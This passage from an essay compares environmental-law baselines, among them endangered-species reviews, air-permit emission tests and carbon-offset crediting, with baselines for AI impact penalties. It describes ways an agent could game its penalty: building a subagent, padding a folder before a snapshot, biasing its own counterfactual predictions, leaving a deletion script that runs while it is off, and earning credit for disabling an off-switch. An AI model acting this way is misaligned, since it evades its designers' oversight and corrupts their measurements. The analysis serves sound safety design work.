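The two wildlife services rewrote the definition of "environmental baseline" while these cases were going through the courts. Before 2019, the term was part of the definition of an action's effects. It covered the past and present impacts of all human activities in the area, along with the expected impacts of federal projects that had already been through review.

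In 2019 the services gave the baseline its own definition and added two sentences. One described the baseline as the condition of the species or habitat without the consequences of the proposed action. The other included the consequences of an agency's ongoing activities and existing facilities if the agency had no discretion to change them. In the Columbia case, the government argued that this definition made the 2020 method lawful. The District of Oregon disagreed, partly because the services had explained in 2019 that a review must cover all discretionary operations, "even those operations that the Federal agency proposes to keep the same".

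The 2024 revision was small. It replaced "consequences" with "impacts" in the sentence about discretion, deleted "ongoing", and specified that the activities and facilities were federal. The services wanted to focus attention on what an agency could choose to do, and they worried that "ongoing" distracted from this.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (2025) proposed restoring the 2019 sentence on discretion. It would also define the baseline as the "current condition" of the species or habitat, evaluated at the time of the proposed action, as one would reasonably expect it to be without the action's consequences. The services say this reflects their existing practice. The wording seems likely to cause more disputes, because it combines two different baselines. A biologist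 can measure a river's current condition after fifty years of dam operation, but would have to forecast what would happen if the dam stopped operating to estimate the river's condition without the consequences of a new licence.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026) that four of six challenged provisions from the 2019 and 2024 rules were unlawful. Ibrahim's list of the cancelled provisions includes the 2019 definition of an action's effects but not the definition of the baseline. The services had told the court that they expected to submit final rules by 31 October 2026. Two separate rules under the Endangered Species Act, on threatened species and on exclusions from critical habitat, became final in July, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules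 on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026). A bill in the House of Representatives would write a definition of the baseline into the Act.

### Agents whose baseline restarts

The Columbia decision helps with the case of the car that has to stop at a red light. The stepwise baseline treats keeping the same speed as doing nothing, much as the fisheries service treated running the dams as usual. The Ninth Circuit instead treated running the dams as a choice the operators were making again.

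A designer could adopt a similar rule that counts anything the agent has started and can still stop as part of what it is doing now. In the shared folder, the agent can reverse its setting at any time before hour 3, so the baseline for that hour would be the 90 files left if it did. The agent would lose 5 points for leaving the setting alone and none for reversing it. Once the files are gone, the baseline could move to the folder's new state.

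The rule must cover only processes that the agent itself started. If it covered everything within the agent's power, the agent would also be responsible for the 10 drafts, because it could cancel the owners' scheduled deletion. The 2024 revision tied the test to the agency's own activities and facilities for a similar purpose.

The harder problem is telling a process from a finished result. The court could separate running a dam from the dam's existence, but the Coosa dams were damaging the riverbed just by holding back water. The front door the agent left open is equally ambiguous, because the agent has finished opening it but the wind can still break the vase.

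If the baseline restarts with each task, the result depends on when the damage appears. Suppose the agent changes the setting during one task and the files disappear during the next. A starting-state baseline would penalise the agent in the second task for a change it made in the first. An inaction baseline that restarted with the second task would already include the deletion, so it would never penalise the agent. If the files disappeared between the two tasks, neither baseline would count the loss. A benchmark such as *Agent-Diff* can't reveal damage that carries over between tasks, because each run begins in a fresh copy of the service.

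Replacing one model with another is the closest parallel to relicensing. The new model takes over the folder as its predecessor left it, including any setting that is still deleting files. If the baseline restarts on the day of the change, neither model's penalty covers the later deletions. The same company usually runs the agent before and after an upgrade, just as Alabama Power owned the dams under both the old licence and the new one. It would make sense for the new model to inherit responsibility for any processes its predecessor left running, provided it also gets the records it needs to find them.

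Agents can also go through these rounds far more quickly than dam operators. Fifty 30-year dam licences would take 1,500 years, but an agent that does fifty tasks a day, each deleting 2% of what remains in a folder, could delete 64% of the folder in one day.

### Reasons to let the baseline move

A baseline that never moves also has serious faults. The simplest is that it doesn't protect anything created after it was set. If a folder had 100 files when the baseline was set a year ago and has gained 300 since, a penalty for losing files in the baseline wouldn't discourage the agent from deleting the 300 new ones.

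The initial inaction baseline does slightly better, because it can include files that people would have created without the agent. But it leaves out files they created because of the agent. Suppose the agent compiled some sales figures, and a colleague used them to write a report. The report wouldn't exist if the agent had never run, so deleting it brings the folder closer to the baseline. If the penalty counts extra files as well as lost ones, deleting the report lowers the penalty.

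An old baseline may also be unreachable. Nobody can restore the Coosa to its condition before the 1920s, because some of its species may no longer exist anywhere. A penalty based on unreachability would then give the agent no guidance, as in the sushi test.

Even a reachable baseline may be one that nobody wants. The Columbia dams supply power to much of the Pacific Northwest, and people have planned farms and towns around them. The Ninth Circuit may have had good reason to keep the dams' existence in the baseline while reviewing how the operators ran them. Similarly, a designer could include in the baseline the new server to which an agent had moved a company's files, but exclude a faulty synchronisation job the agent had left running.

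One argument in the McKenzie River case is much weaker for software. FERC would have had to reconstruct a river that few people had measured before the dams went up, whereas a designer can easily save a copy of the folder on the first day. A moving baseline could still set the penalty, so that the agent isn't penalised for every departure from that copy, while a person compares the folder with the copy from time to time. If the 5% limit applied to the total loss, the agent that removed 2% per task would come to that person's attention after the third task.

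The person would still have to work out which losses the agent caused, because the total would include files the owners had deleted themselves. The total should also be kept out of the agent's reward, because including it would bring back the incentive to interfere.

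## Whether the party being measured can shape its own reference point

A copy of the folder from the first day is a fair baseline only if the agent had no influence over what the folder contained that day, and a forecast is fair only if the agent didn't supply it. American air pollution law has had both problems for decades, because a company that wants to rebuild an old plant picks its own baseline period and also writes the forecast that officials compare with that baseline.

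The programme in question, New Source Review, requires a permit before anyone builds a major source of pollution or makes a "major modification" to an existing one. Plants that were already running when Congress created the programme in 1977 need no permit until their owners modify them. A permit usually means installing modern pollution controls, which can be very expensive. The test in the Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR § 52.21* (2020) is a subtraction, added up over the existing units that a project affects:

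projected actual emissions − baseline actual emissions ≥ significant amount

For sulphur dioxide, the significant amount is 40 tons a year. An owner who can raise the baseline or lower the projection can avoid the permit.

### The best two years in ten

Since 2002, the owner of an industrial plant has been able to set the baseline by averaging any 24 consecutive months from the previous ten years. Owners of power plants may look back only five years.

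Suppose a paper mill usually emits 1,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, but averaged 1,600 during two busy years some time ago. Its owner plans a renovation and expects the mill to emit 1,550 tons a year afterwards. The table shows the increase under three possible baselines.

| Baseline period | Baseline | Increase when emissions reach 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| Last two years | 1,000 | 550 |
| All ten years | 1,120 | 430 |
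| Two years chosen by the owner | 1,600 | None |

The mill can therefore pollute 55% more than usual without this counting as an "increase". The length of the period matters less than who selects from it, since an average over all ten years would still show a rise more than ten times the threshold. The owner may also choose different years for different pollutants, so the complete baseline may combine emission levels that the mill never had at the same time.

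States and environmental groups challenged this rule in *State of New York v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2005). The states argued that "increases" has an ordinary meaning. They said that to find out whether a weather system has raised the temperature, one compares it with the temperature just before the system arrived, not five or ten years earlier. The EPA answered that if the system arrives in the evening, the last afternoon reading is a poor comparison too. The D.C. Circuit found the word ambiguous and let the agency choose.

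The EPA had fairly good reasons for the change. Under the old rule, which normally used the last two years, a recession lowered a plant's baseline, and so did a voluntary cut in pollution. A study of nine industries had found business cycles of up to eight years and recommended using at least ten years of data. As safeguards, the new rule requires the owner to have adequate records for the chosen period, leave out emissions that broke the legal limits of the time, and lower the baseline to match any stricter limits since then.

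An environmental group estimated that 1,273 plants in 12 states could raise their emissions by nearly 1.4 million tons in total. The EPA predicted a negligible effect, objecting that the group had assumed plants would pollute up to their old levels. These were forecasts, so they don't show what plant owners did.

Newmont, a mining company, argued that if the baseline is a plant's actual emissions, owners have to "use it or lose it", so they deliberately keep polluting to protect their right to pollute later. It wanted states to be able to use the plant's permitted emissions instead. The judges replied that the rule was closer to using it for 24 months in ten years or losing it. They accepted that the incentive might be perverse, but inferred that the EPA thought the risk minor compared with the benefit of catching real increases. An agent could respond to such an incentive more easily than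 a mill, because extra activity takes it very little effort. A designer who wants to allow for busy and quiet periods should average over all of them and not let the agent, or the company running it, pick the busiest.

### Actual and potential emissions

The EPA used to rely on a test that left owners less room for judgement. It compared a plant's past emissions with the most the plant could emit after the change if it ran continuously. In a 1989 case, a cement company in Puerto Rico wanted to replace old kilns, which ran 60% of the time, with a new one. The new kiln would pollute less at the same output, but more at full capacity. A federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that the company needed a permit.

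The Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result in *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly* (1990), which concerned a power plant whose owner planned extensive renovations. The court rejected the EPA's assumption that the plant would run continuously but upheld all the agency's other positions. In 1992 the agency let power companies forecast their actual emissions instead, and in 2002 it extended this option to other industries.

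The newer test uses a more realistic description of the future, but the owner now supplies it. Owners may also subtract emissions caused by growth in demand if the old plant could have produced them during the baseline period and they are unrelated to the project.

Attainable utility resembles the older test, since it measures what an agent could do rather than what it is likely to do. An agent can't lower that penalty by promising restraint, but it can try to move its abilities somewhere the penalty doesn't measure.

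### A forecast of zero

In 2010 DTE Energy spent $65 million overhauling a unit at its coal-fired power station in Monroe, Michigan. The day before work began, the company sent the state a forecast that emissions would rise by 3,701 tons of sulphur dioxide and 4,096 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It attributed all 7,797 tons to growth in demand, so it counted no increase from the overhaul and started work without a permit.

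In the first appeal, *United States v. DTE Energy Company* (2013), the Sixth Circuit considered whether the EPA could object before anyone had measured the results. Two of the three judges held that it could if the company had broken the rules for making forecasts. Judge Rogers described the system as a compromise in which owners forecast and report without waiting for approval. If the EPA could second-guess every forecast, owners would in effect need permission for every project. If it could never object in advance, there would be no review before construction.

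The case returned to the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. DTE Energy Company* (2017). Judge Daughtrey found nothing in the record to support the figure for demand. When the EPA reran the company's own computer model, it showed demand falling. The old unit already ran whenever it could, but breakdowns kept it out of service almost 20% of the time. The overhaul would let it run at least 12 more days a year. Daughtrey therefore thought the company couldn't show that the old unit could have produced the extra emissions, or that they were unrelated to the overhaul.

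Only Daughtrey signed that reasoning. Batchelder agreed to send the case back because the 2013 decision required it, and Rogers dissented. Batchelder also pointed out that emissions had fallen after the overhaul. All three judges accepted that, under the 2013 decision, this drop could not excuse a defective forecast. The ruling let the government's case continue but did not find that DTE had broken the law.

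Daughtrey's analysis is still more useful to a designer, because it shows how to check a counterfactual that nobody can observe. The designer can rerun the model and see whether the old plant could physically have done what the forecast assumes.

### The rules in 2026

Pruitt, then head of the EPA, responded to the second ruling with a memo, *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (2017). Under the memo, according to E&E News' *Pruitt backs off enforcement of power plant program*, the agency would no longer challenge forecasts unless the company had made a clear error or ignored the required procedure. Four days later the Supreme Court declined to hear DTE's appeal, as Utility Dive reported. The EPA rescinded the memo in December 2022.

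Another company in the DTE group has since lost a similar case. EES Coke, which makes fuel for steelworks near Detroit, asked the state in 2014 to remove a limit on burning one of its gases. The company's own analysis concluded that removing the limit was not a major modification, and the state approved the change. By 2018 the plant was emitting over 3,200 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, against a baseline of under 2,100, according to the Justice Department's *Court Orders EES Coke Battery to Comply with Clean Air Act*. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *United States v. EES Coke Battery, LLC* (2026), Judge Drain imposed a penalty of about $100 million on EES Coke and three DTE companies. The penalty exceeded the roughly $70 million they had saved by not complying, but it came more than eleven years after the faulty analysis.

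Owners can also influence the result by choosing what to count as one project. Henderson (2026), in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, upheld a 2020 rule that lets them subtract a project's reductions from its increases at the first step of the test. The opinion illustrates the challengers' concern with a plant that makes three changes, two that add 30 and 60 tons and one that cuts 25. If the owner groups the 60-ton increase with the 25-ton cut, that project adds 35 tons and the other adds 30. Both stay under the 40-ton threshold, although the plant's emissions rise by 65 tons.

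The D.C. Circuit thought existing definitions and enforcement protected well enough against false groupings. It was less sure about reductions that come late. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for instance, was building two gas turbines at a coal plant without a permit because it counted future reductions from coal units it hadn't yet retired, so old and new units could run together for a time. The court left challenges to particular projects for later cases. It also noted that its 2005 decision still binds, even though courts no longer defer to agencies as they did then, so the choice of two years in ten survives. The EPA's agenda for 2026 includes a final rule on what counts as beginning construction, according to ALL4's *Good News on New Source Review*.

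### When the existing conditions are unlawful

Federal law removes illegal emissions from a plant's baseline, but the baseline in a California environmental review can include the results of illegal activity. In *Riverwatch v. County of San Diego* (1999), opponents of a planned quarry wanted the review to account for earlier illegal mining. A state appeals court held that the county could use the land's existing condition as the baseline. It reasoned that an environmental report is a poor place to determine an applicant's past wrongdoing, and that other officials can enforce the law. *Fat v. County of Sacramento* (2002) followed the same approach for the airport that had expanded without a permit.

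The practical argument for this is that working out what the airport would have been like without the violation could take years of dispute, and the result would be a hypothetical airport that nobody had measured. But this reasoning depends on someone else punishing the violation. If nobody does, an owner gains by expanding first and applying later, because the expansion then counts as part of the surroundings.

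The impact penalty may be the only enforcement an agent faces, so the federal approach suits agents better. It should also be easier to apply to a folder than to a quarry. If an agent has deleted 20 files without permission, the designer can use the log to include them in the baseline, even if nobody can restore the files themselves.

### A refinery's worst days

Ten years after the ruling on a refinery's unused permits, a California appeals court considered another refinery baseline. Tesoro wanted to change how it ran two neighbouring refineries and close a heavily polluting unit, which would reduce emissions overall. The air quality district set the baseline at the 98th percentile of daily emissions over two years, excluding the top 2% as outliers. Environmentalists wanted to use the average. Conditions had reached the peak on only 15 of 760 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *California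 Court Provides Practical Guidance On Affixing The "Baseline"* (2020).

The court allowed the near-peak baseline. Unlike the permitted maximum in the earlier case, these emissions had actually occurred. The district had compared them with the emissions it expected on the worst days after the project, and smog does the most harm to people with asthma on the worst days. The district had also taken the 98th percentile from the EPA's approach to national air standards. One judge dissented because a peak baseline overstates existing pollution, making a project's addition look smaller.

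The dissent has a point when a project affects ordinary days more than bad ones. Suppose a refinery emits 100 pounds on most days and 160 on its worst, and a project raises the ordinary days to 150. Comparing peaks shows no change, although people breathe 50% more pollution on a typical day. The majority's choice to compare peaks makes sense for short bursts of smog, but it would protect files poorly, because losing a file is as permanent on a quiet day as on a busy one.

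California's courts have given agencies similar freedom in other cases. Snell & Wilmer's *New CEQA Cases Approve of Flexibility in Determining Environmental Baseline* describes two 2015 rulings. In one, a city's baseline included over 5,000 daily car trips to a department store that had closed in 2006, because the building had been fully occupied for more than 30 years before that. In the other, a state commission used a five-year average of sand mining because mining in the latest year was unusually low. An average is harder to manipulate than a peak. A company that doubled its mining for one year in five would double its peak but raise its average by only 20%.

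### Building a second agent

An agent under the stepwise baseline has a more direct way to shape its reference point. Stuart Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows how it could escape the penalty by building a subagent, a second agent that pursues the same reward. Once the subagent exists, the first agent does nothing at every step. The stepwise baseline asks what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and that is exactly what did happen:

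if aₜ₋₁ = ∅, then sₜ = T_∅(sₜ₋₁) = s′ₜ, so d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 0

The subagent's actions are now part of T_∅, which describes how the world changes when the agent is idle. The subagent could delete the whole folder without any penalty. The choice of deviation measure doesn't matter, because every measure gives zero when the actual and baseline states are the same. In a world with random events, some penalty may remain, but it would partly reflect chance.

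The initial inaction baseline does better because an agent that had never acted would never have built the subagent. If the subagent deletes 50 files, those files still exist in the baseline, so the penalty is 50 whichever agent deleted them. This works for measures that describe the world without reference to any particular agent, which Armstrong calls non-indexical. One example is the list of billions of measurements in the early proposal about a signal on a wire.

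Unlike a count of files, attainable utility depends on what this particular agent could achieve, so a penalty based on it can miss abilities that a subagent gains. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, one participant explains that such a penalty may stop the agent from gaining the power to teleport but wouldn't stop the subagent from gaining it, as long as the subagent didn't use its powers in ways that raised the first agent's auxiliary rewards.

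A commenter objected that the stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts misses every delayed effect, so subagents don't create a new problem for it. With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty when it creates the subagent, if the forecast includes a subagent action that the measure counts. The commenter suggested an auxiliary reward for reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed.

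The reply was that the agent is penalized only once, when it creates the subagent. A capable subagent can also control its effect on the auxiliary rewards very precisely, so creating it may incur a smaller penalty than any other useful plan. On the winding road, handing the wheel to a subagent would replace a penalty at every bend with a single one. The reply seems right about the incentive, but how much this reduces the total penalty depends on the measure and on how far ahead the forecast extends. If the subagent waits to act until after the forecast ends, even creating it may incur no penalty.

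The derivation holds in any deterministic world where the agent can build a suitable subagent and then stay idle, but Armstrong reports no experiment in which an agent learned to do this. The five gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used contained nothing an agent could use to build another agent, so their results don't count against the derivation.

### Acting before the first snapshot

An agent can also change the baseline before measurement starts. The reviewer described earlier objects only when a task removes more than 5% of a folder's files, so the agent may delete 50 files from a folder of 1,000. If it first creates 1,000 empty files, the next snapshot contains 2,000, and it may delete 100 of the originals. Running a mill hard for two years before renovating it raises the baseline in the same way. The agent could also delete files before the snapshot, so that those deletions aren't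 counted.

Whether an agent has a reason to shape its own baseline depends on how it is rewarded. If training adds up the reward over several tasks, the agent can gain overall by giving up some reward in the first task to get more in the second. If training scores each task separately and no later result affects an earlier score, the agent gains nothing by preparing the baseline. This is also an argument from the definitions, not an experimental finding.

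The obvious precaution is to take the snapshot before the agent gets any access. If an agent works in the same place for months, the designer could keep several earlier snapshots and choose among them without telling the agent which one will count. Padding the folder would then help the agent only if it started before the earliest snapshot.

### When the agent supplies the counterfactual

The closest parallel to DTE's forecast is an agent that predicts its own baseline. One reason to use the agent's own model for the forecast is that it may be the most accurate model of the surroundings. But suppose one neural network both chooses actions and predicts the baseline state, and training adjusts the whole network to raise the penalised reward. The network can then lower the penalty either by doing less damage or by predicting that the damage would have happened anyway. This can happen without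 any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever raises the score.

Training the predictor separately, and only for accuracy, removes the agent's direct incentive to shape the baseline. An indirect incentive remains, because the agent may learn to act where the predictor's errors favour it. The experiments on learned counterfactual models measured prediction accuracy and how well agents performed using the predictions, but didn't test whether an agent under an impact penalty would exploit the errors. For now, the argument for this risk rests on general reasoning about training and on the behaviour of companies in a similar position.

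Daughtrey's checks carry over fairly well. The designer can rerun the forecast with a different model and require evidence for any loss the agent attributes to someone else, such as a log entry for a scheduled job. The designer could also switch the agent off on randomly chosen days and compare what happens with the agent's predictions. But the agent could leave behind a script that deletes files whenever it is off, so that its absence looks harmful. A copy of the folder that the agent has never touched would avoid this, although it would soon lack the changes the folder's owners make each day.

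## Whether doing better than the baseline should earn credit

An agent that inflates its own baseline can at best reduce its penalty to zero, so it gains no more than the penalty it would otherwise have received for real damage. That limit disappears if the agent also earns reward for leaving the world better than the baseline.

Suppose a forest loses 40 hectares and its owner pays for each hectare lost above a baseline of 30. Raising the baseline to 40 saves the owner the charge for 10 hectares, and raising it further saves nothing. If the owner is also paid for each hectare by which the loss falls below the baseline, raising the baseline from 40 to 100 earns the owner payment for 60 hectares, although the condition of the forest hasn't changed.

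Environmental credit markets pay this way. A project that prevents pollution or deforestation receives credits, which a company or government can buy instead of cutting its own emissions. The trade doesn't harm the climate if each credit represents a reduction that the sale made possible. If the reduction would have happened anyway, the trade increases total emissions.

Additionality is the property of an improvement that would not have happened without the credited project. Suppose a developer forecasts that a forest will lose 100 hectares. With the project in place it loses 40, and without the project it would have lost 50. The developer receives credit for 60 hectares, but only 10 of them are additional. In symbols, with F for the forecast, C for the loss that would have happened anyway and A for the actual loss:

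credited − real = (F − A) − (C − A) = F − C

The actual loss cancels out, so the developer gets the same 50 hectares of unearned credit however well or badly the project works.

| Loss with the project | Credited | Real improvement | Unearned credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | −10 | 50 |

In the last row the project makes deforestation worse and still earns 40 hectares of credit.

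### A waste gas worth more than the product

The best evidence on how producers respond to such payments comes from factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. Making it also produces HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that let projects in developing countries sell credits to richer countries, a factory earned 11,700 credits for each ton of HFC-23 it destroyed.

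Making a kilogram of HCFC-22 typically also produced about 30 grams of HFC-23. Destroying those 30 grams cost about 9 cents and earned 0.351 credits, worth €3.51 at a price of €10 per credit. The kilogram of HCFC-22 sold for only about €1.60. *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (Wara, 2007) was an early critique of these projects.

The scheme's rules capped two quantities to prevent this problem. A factory could earn credits only up to its highest yearly output of HCFC-22 between 2000 and 2004, and only up to a fixed ratio of waste gas to product. That ratio was the lower of 3% and the factory's own lowest yearly figure from the same period. The caps limited the damage, but the factories' behaviour then followed them closely.

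Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a formal request to change the rules, used 163 monitoring reports from the registered projects. Of the 17 factories that had received credits, 11 kept their waste ratio at or just above the highest level that earned credit, although the ratio had varied much more before crediting began. One factory made 15 to 20 tons of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its yearly cap, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. According to *Note on AM0001* by the CDM Methodologies Panel, the scheme's technical advisers, 12 factories stopped production when they reached the cap.

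Two factories used up their yearly allowance early and then could earn nothing for a whole monitoring period, during which both produced much less waste gas per ton of product. At one factory the ratio averaged 1.1% over five months, although it had never been below 1.64% in the years used to set its cap. The panel pointed out that the ratio can vary with the age of the catalyst and how hard a plant is running, but this factory's output was normal at the time. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, reached the same conclusion from the project data and added that the scheme's rules seemed to mainly determine how much HCFC-22 the factories made.

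According to the campaign group CDM Watch (2011), the scheme's board suspended the crediting method in 2010, and the board's advisers proposed lowering the 3% cap to 1% or 1.4%.

Two Russian factories provide an even clearer comparison, because their caps were removed. They sold credits under Joint Implementation, a related scheme for countries with their own emission limits. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, report that two of the factories' projects dropped the caps in June 2011, retroactive to January 2010. In the second quarter of 2011, waste gas rose abruptly to levels the factories had never reported before, and it stayed there. Most of the rise came from producing more waste per unit of product, not from making more product. The factories also produced waste sulphur hexafluoride, another strong greenhouse gas. At one of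 them, it rose from 2% of the useful product to 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

Kollmuss and colleagues report that 28 to 33 million credits were unearned, or 66% to 79% of those issued for the periods without caps. Auditors didn't prevent this. One auditor confirmed the original project documents, which stated that the factories already destroyed some of their HFC-23 before the projects began, and a different auditor confirmed the revised documents, which stated that they had destroyed none.

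### Whether the errors cancel out

The caps also left some real reductions without credit. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) compared the two kinds of error for 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. They consider the destruction equipment itself almost certainly additional, because a factory has no reason to buy it unless someone pays for it, but the factory may still get credit for too many tons. The table shows their results, in tons of HFC-23, for the scheme as it probably worked.

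| Assumed emissions without the scheme | Credit without reduction | Reduction without credit | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | 7,977 more |
| Middle | 5,926 | 5,941 | 15 fewer |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | 34,000 fewer |

Munnings and colleagues consider the middle row the most likely and conclude that the errors roughly cancelled out. But the growth rate in that row comes from one expert's estimate of how much a single factory might raise its emissions, and the other rows differ from it by thousands of tons. The low row assumes that factories would have installed the equipment without payment, but Munnings and colleagues found no sign of this outside the scheme. So the projects may well have done more good than their critics thought.

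Errors that cancel across a whole industry don't help the designer of an agent much, though. Each factory responded to its own payments, and training likewise strengthens whatever behavior raises one agent's score. The reductions that earned no credit did not discourage a factory from running at its cap.

Measurements of the air show that the factories did destroy the gas. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, estimate global HFC-23 emissions from its concentration in the air at remote stations. From 1995 to 2014, these estimates differed from expected emissions by only 700 tons a year on average. That period includes 2010 and 2011, when factories in the scheme were destroying nearly 10,000 tons a year.

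The agreement then ended. Over the next few years, a few developing countries reported destroying over 15 thousand tons more per year, but emissions measured in the air did not fall accordingly. In 2023 the world emitted about 14.2 thousand tons, which was 11.4 to 12.8 thousand more than reports could explain. Montzka and colleagues don't know why. Factories may have destroyed less than they reported, or there may be an unidentified source.

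Measuring the air can therefore expose a false report of how much gas a factory destroyed, but it can't show whether the factory would have made the gas without the credits, because gas that the factory makes and then burns leaves no trace in the air.

### Why a regulator may pay for a harm it could have refused to reward

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that a regulator may issue unearned credits even if it knows the true baseline, so better forecasts may not be enough. Calel describes this as a game in which a developer decides whether to build a polluting factory, and the regulator then decides whether to issue credits for cleaning it up.

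Suppose the factory would emit 100 tons without cleaning equipment and 10 with it, while the developer's next best investment would emit 5. The factory earns a profit of 20 and the other investment earns 30, so without credits the developer doesn't build the factory. The equipment costs 10, and the credits for avoiding 90 tons are worth 45. With the equipment and the credits, the factory earns 20 + 45 − 10 = 55, so the developer builds it.

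The regulator would rather the factory had never existed. But once the factory is running, the choice is between 100 tons of emissions without credits and 10 tons with them, so the regulator issues the credits. It can announce beforehand that it won't issue them, but the developer has no reason to believe it. Emissions end up at 10 tons instead of 5, and the developer has 90 credits to sell. Calel argues that playing the game repeatedly doesn't help either, because the developer does best by building every time. The regulator can fix this by making its refusal binding or by paying for the equipment directly from a fund.

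An agent's designer is in a stronger position than this regulator if a program calculates the reward. The program will always give no credit for preventing harm that the agent itself set in motion, provided the designer wrote that rule and the program can recognise the case. People who score an agent's work afterwards are more like the regulator. If they see the agent stop a deletion just in time, they will probably be glad, and may reward it without asking how the deletion came to be scheduled.

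### Forests that may not have been in danger

With forests, the main weakness has been the forecast of how much would disappear without the project. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 project sites in six countries and compared the projects' own forecasts with losses in synthetic controls, which are weighted combinations of unprotected areas chosen to resemble the project area before the project began. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed.

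A forecast can be too high without anyone intending it. In 2020 West and three co-authors found a similar gap for projects in the Brazilian Amazon, partly because deforestation across the region fell after the developers made their forecasts. The projects received credit for a decline that also happened elsewhere.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the 2023 study to be retracted or heavily revised. One of their objections concerns the satellite data. If the satellite detects a share R_d of real clearings and wrongly marks a share R_f of intact forest as cleared, the measured difference between two areas of equal size is:

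measured difference = true difference × (R_d − R_f)

For wet tropical forest they use rates of 0.83 and 0.002, so the data miss about 17% of a project's benefit. For drier parts of Africa the rates are 0.19 and 0.08, and the data miss 89%.

They also object to the control areas. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects dense rainforest, but three of its four control areas are mostly savanna. The whole project area had been open to logging companies, but none of the control land had been. Mitchard and colleagues ran two tests of whether each control had closely followed its project area before the project began, and 24 of 30 controls failed at least one. The results were also unstable. Removing one filter from the matching procedure reversed the result for seven projects, including one in Colombia that went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500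 hectares more.

Finally, West and colleagues compared the real reductions with the 89 million credits the projects had forecast rather than the 65 million they had issued. Correcting this and another calculation error raises the share of credits backed by real reductions from 6.1% to 9.8%.

Some of the critics have an interest in the outcome. One sits on an advisory group of Verra, the organisation whose standard the projects used, and Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) separately objects to the small sample. Their technical points still need an answer. If the satellite errors applied evenly, the 9.8% would become about 12% at wet-forest rates and about 89% at dry-forest rates, so the estimate depends heavily on which rates are right for each project. The criticisms show that the true share is uncertain, but not that the projects earned their credits, because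 a developer's forecast is also a counterfactual and would have to pass the same tests.

Since 2023 Verra has been moving projects to a method in which it supplies the baseline. It starts from deforestation across a whole region and divides the expected loss among projects according to risk. Developers no longer make the forecast they profit from, but they still choose which forests to enrol. Suppose the average site in a region is expected to lose 50 hectares, but half of the sites would really lose 80 and the others 20. If the owners of the safer sites know this and only they join, each receives 30 hectares of unearned credit, even though the regional forecast is perfectly accurate. Munnings and colleagues call this adverse selection. A map of local risks reduces the problem only to the extent that it distinguishes the safer sites from the riskier ones.

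### Credit against an assumed decline

Biodiversity offsets have the same weakness. A builder who destroys habitat can compensate by protecting habitat elsewhere, and the size of the credit depends on how fast the protected habitat would otherwise have declined. *Locking in loss* (Maron et al., 2015) compared the rates of decline implied by Australian offset policies with recent rates of vegetation loss. On average, the implied rate was more than five times the recent one.

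Suppose a policy assumes that 100 hectares of woodland will shrink by 4% a year, when the real rate is 0.8%. Over ten years, the assumed loss is about 34 hectares and the real one about 8. The policy would therefore let a builder destroy 34 hectares in exchange for saving 8.

Even if the forecast is accurate and the woodland would have shrunk by 34 hectares, the builder who protects it is allowed to destroy 34 hectares elsewhere. If the builder does so, the total still falls by 34 hectares. The offset achieves no net loss only relative to a declining baseline.

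English planning law requires most new developments to increase the habitat's value by 10% from what it was before development. This gives an owner a reason to clear the land before anyone surveys it. Under Schedule 7A to the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, if someone degraded the habitat on or after 30 January 2020 without planning permission, it is valued as it was before they did so. The government introduced the bill that became the Environment Act on that date, so owners had little chance to clear land in response to the bill. Californian courts, by contrast, have accepted the condition of land after illegal mining as the baseline.

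### What an agent's penalty does with improvements

An impact penalty can treat an improvement in three ways. A decrease-only measure, such as relative reachability in its original form, penalizes losses but not gains. An absolute measure, such as attainable utility, penalizes both. A signed measure subtracts gains from losses, so an agent that does better than the baseline earns reward. The table applies each measure to the shared folder at hour 3, using the initial inaction baseline of 90 files.

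| What the agent does after hour 1 | Files at hour 3 | Decrease-only | Absolute | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Reverses its own setting | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancels the scheduled job | 95 | −5 | −15 | +5 |
| Does both | 100 | 0 | −10 | +10 |

The signed measure rewards the agent for keeping drafts that their owners want to delete. It also lets a gain in one place cancel a loss in another, so in the third row the agent earns net credit despite destroying 5 files that people wanted. The absolute measure, by contrast, penalizes even welcome gains.

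Giving credit would be especially dangerous with attainable utility, where avoiding shutdown counts as a gain. The absolute measure penalizes that gain, but a signed version would reward the agent for disabling its off-switch.

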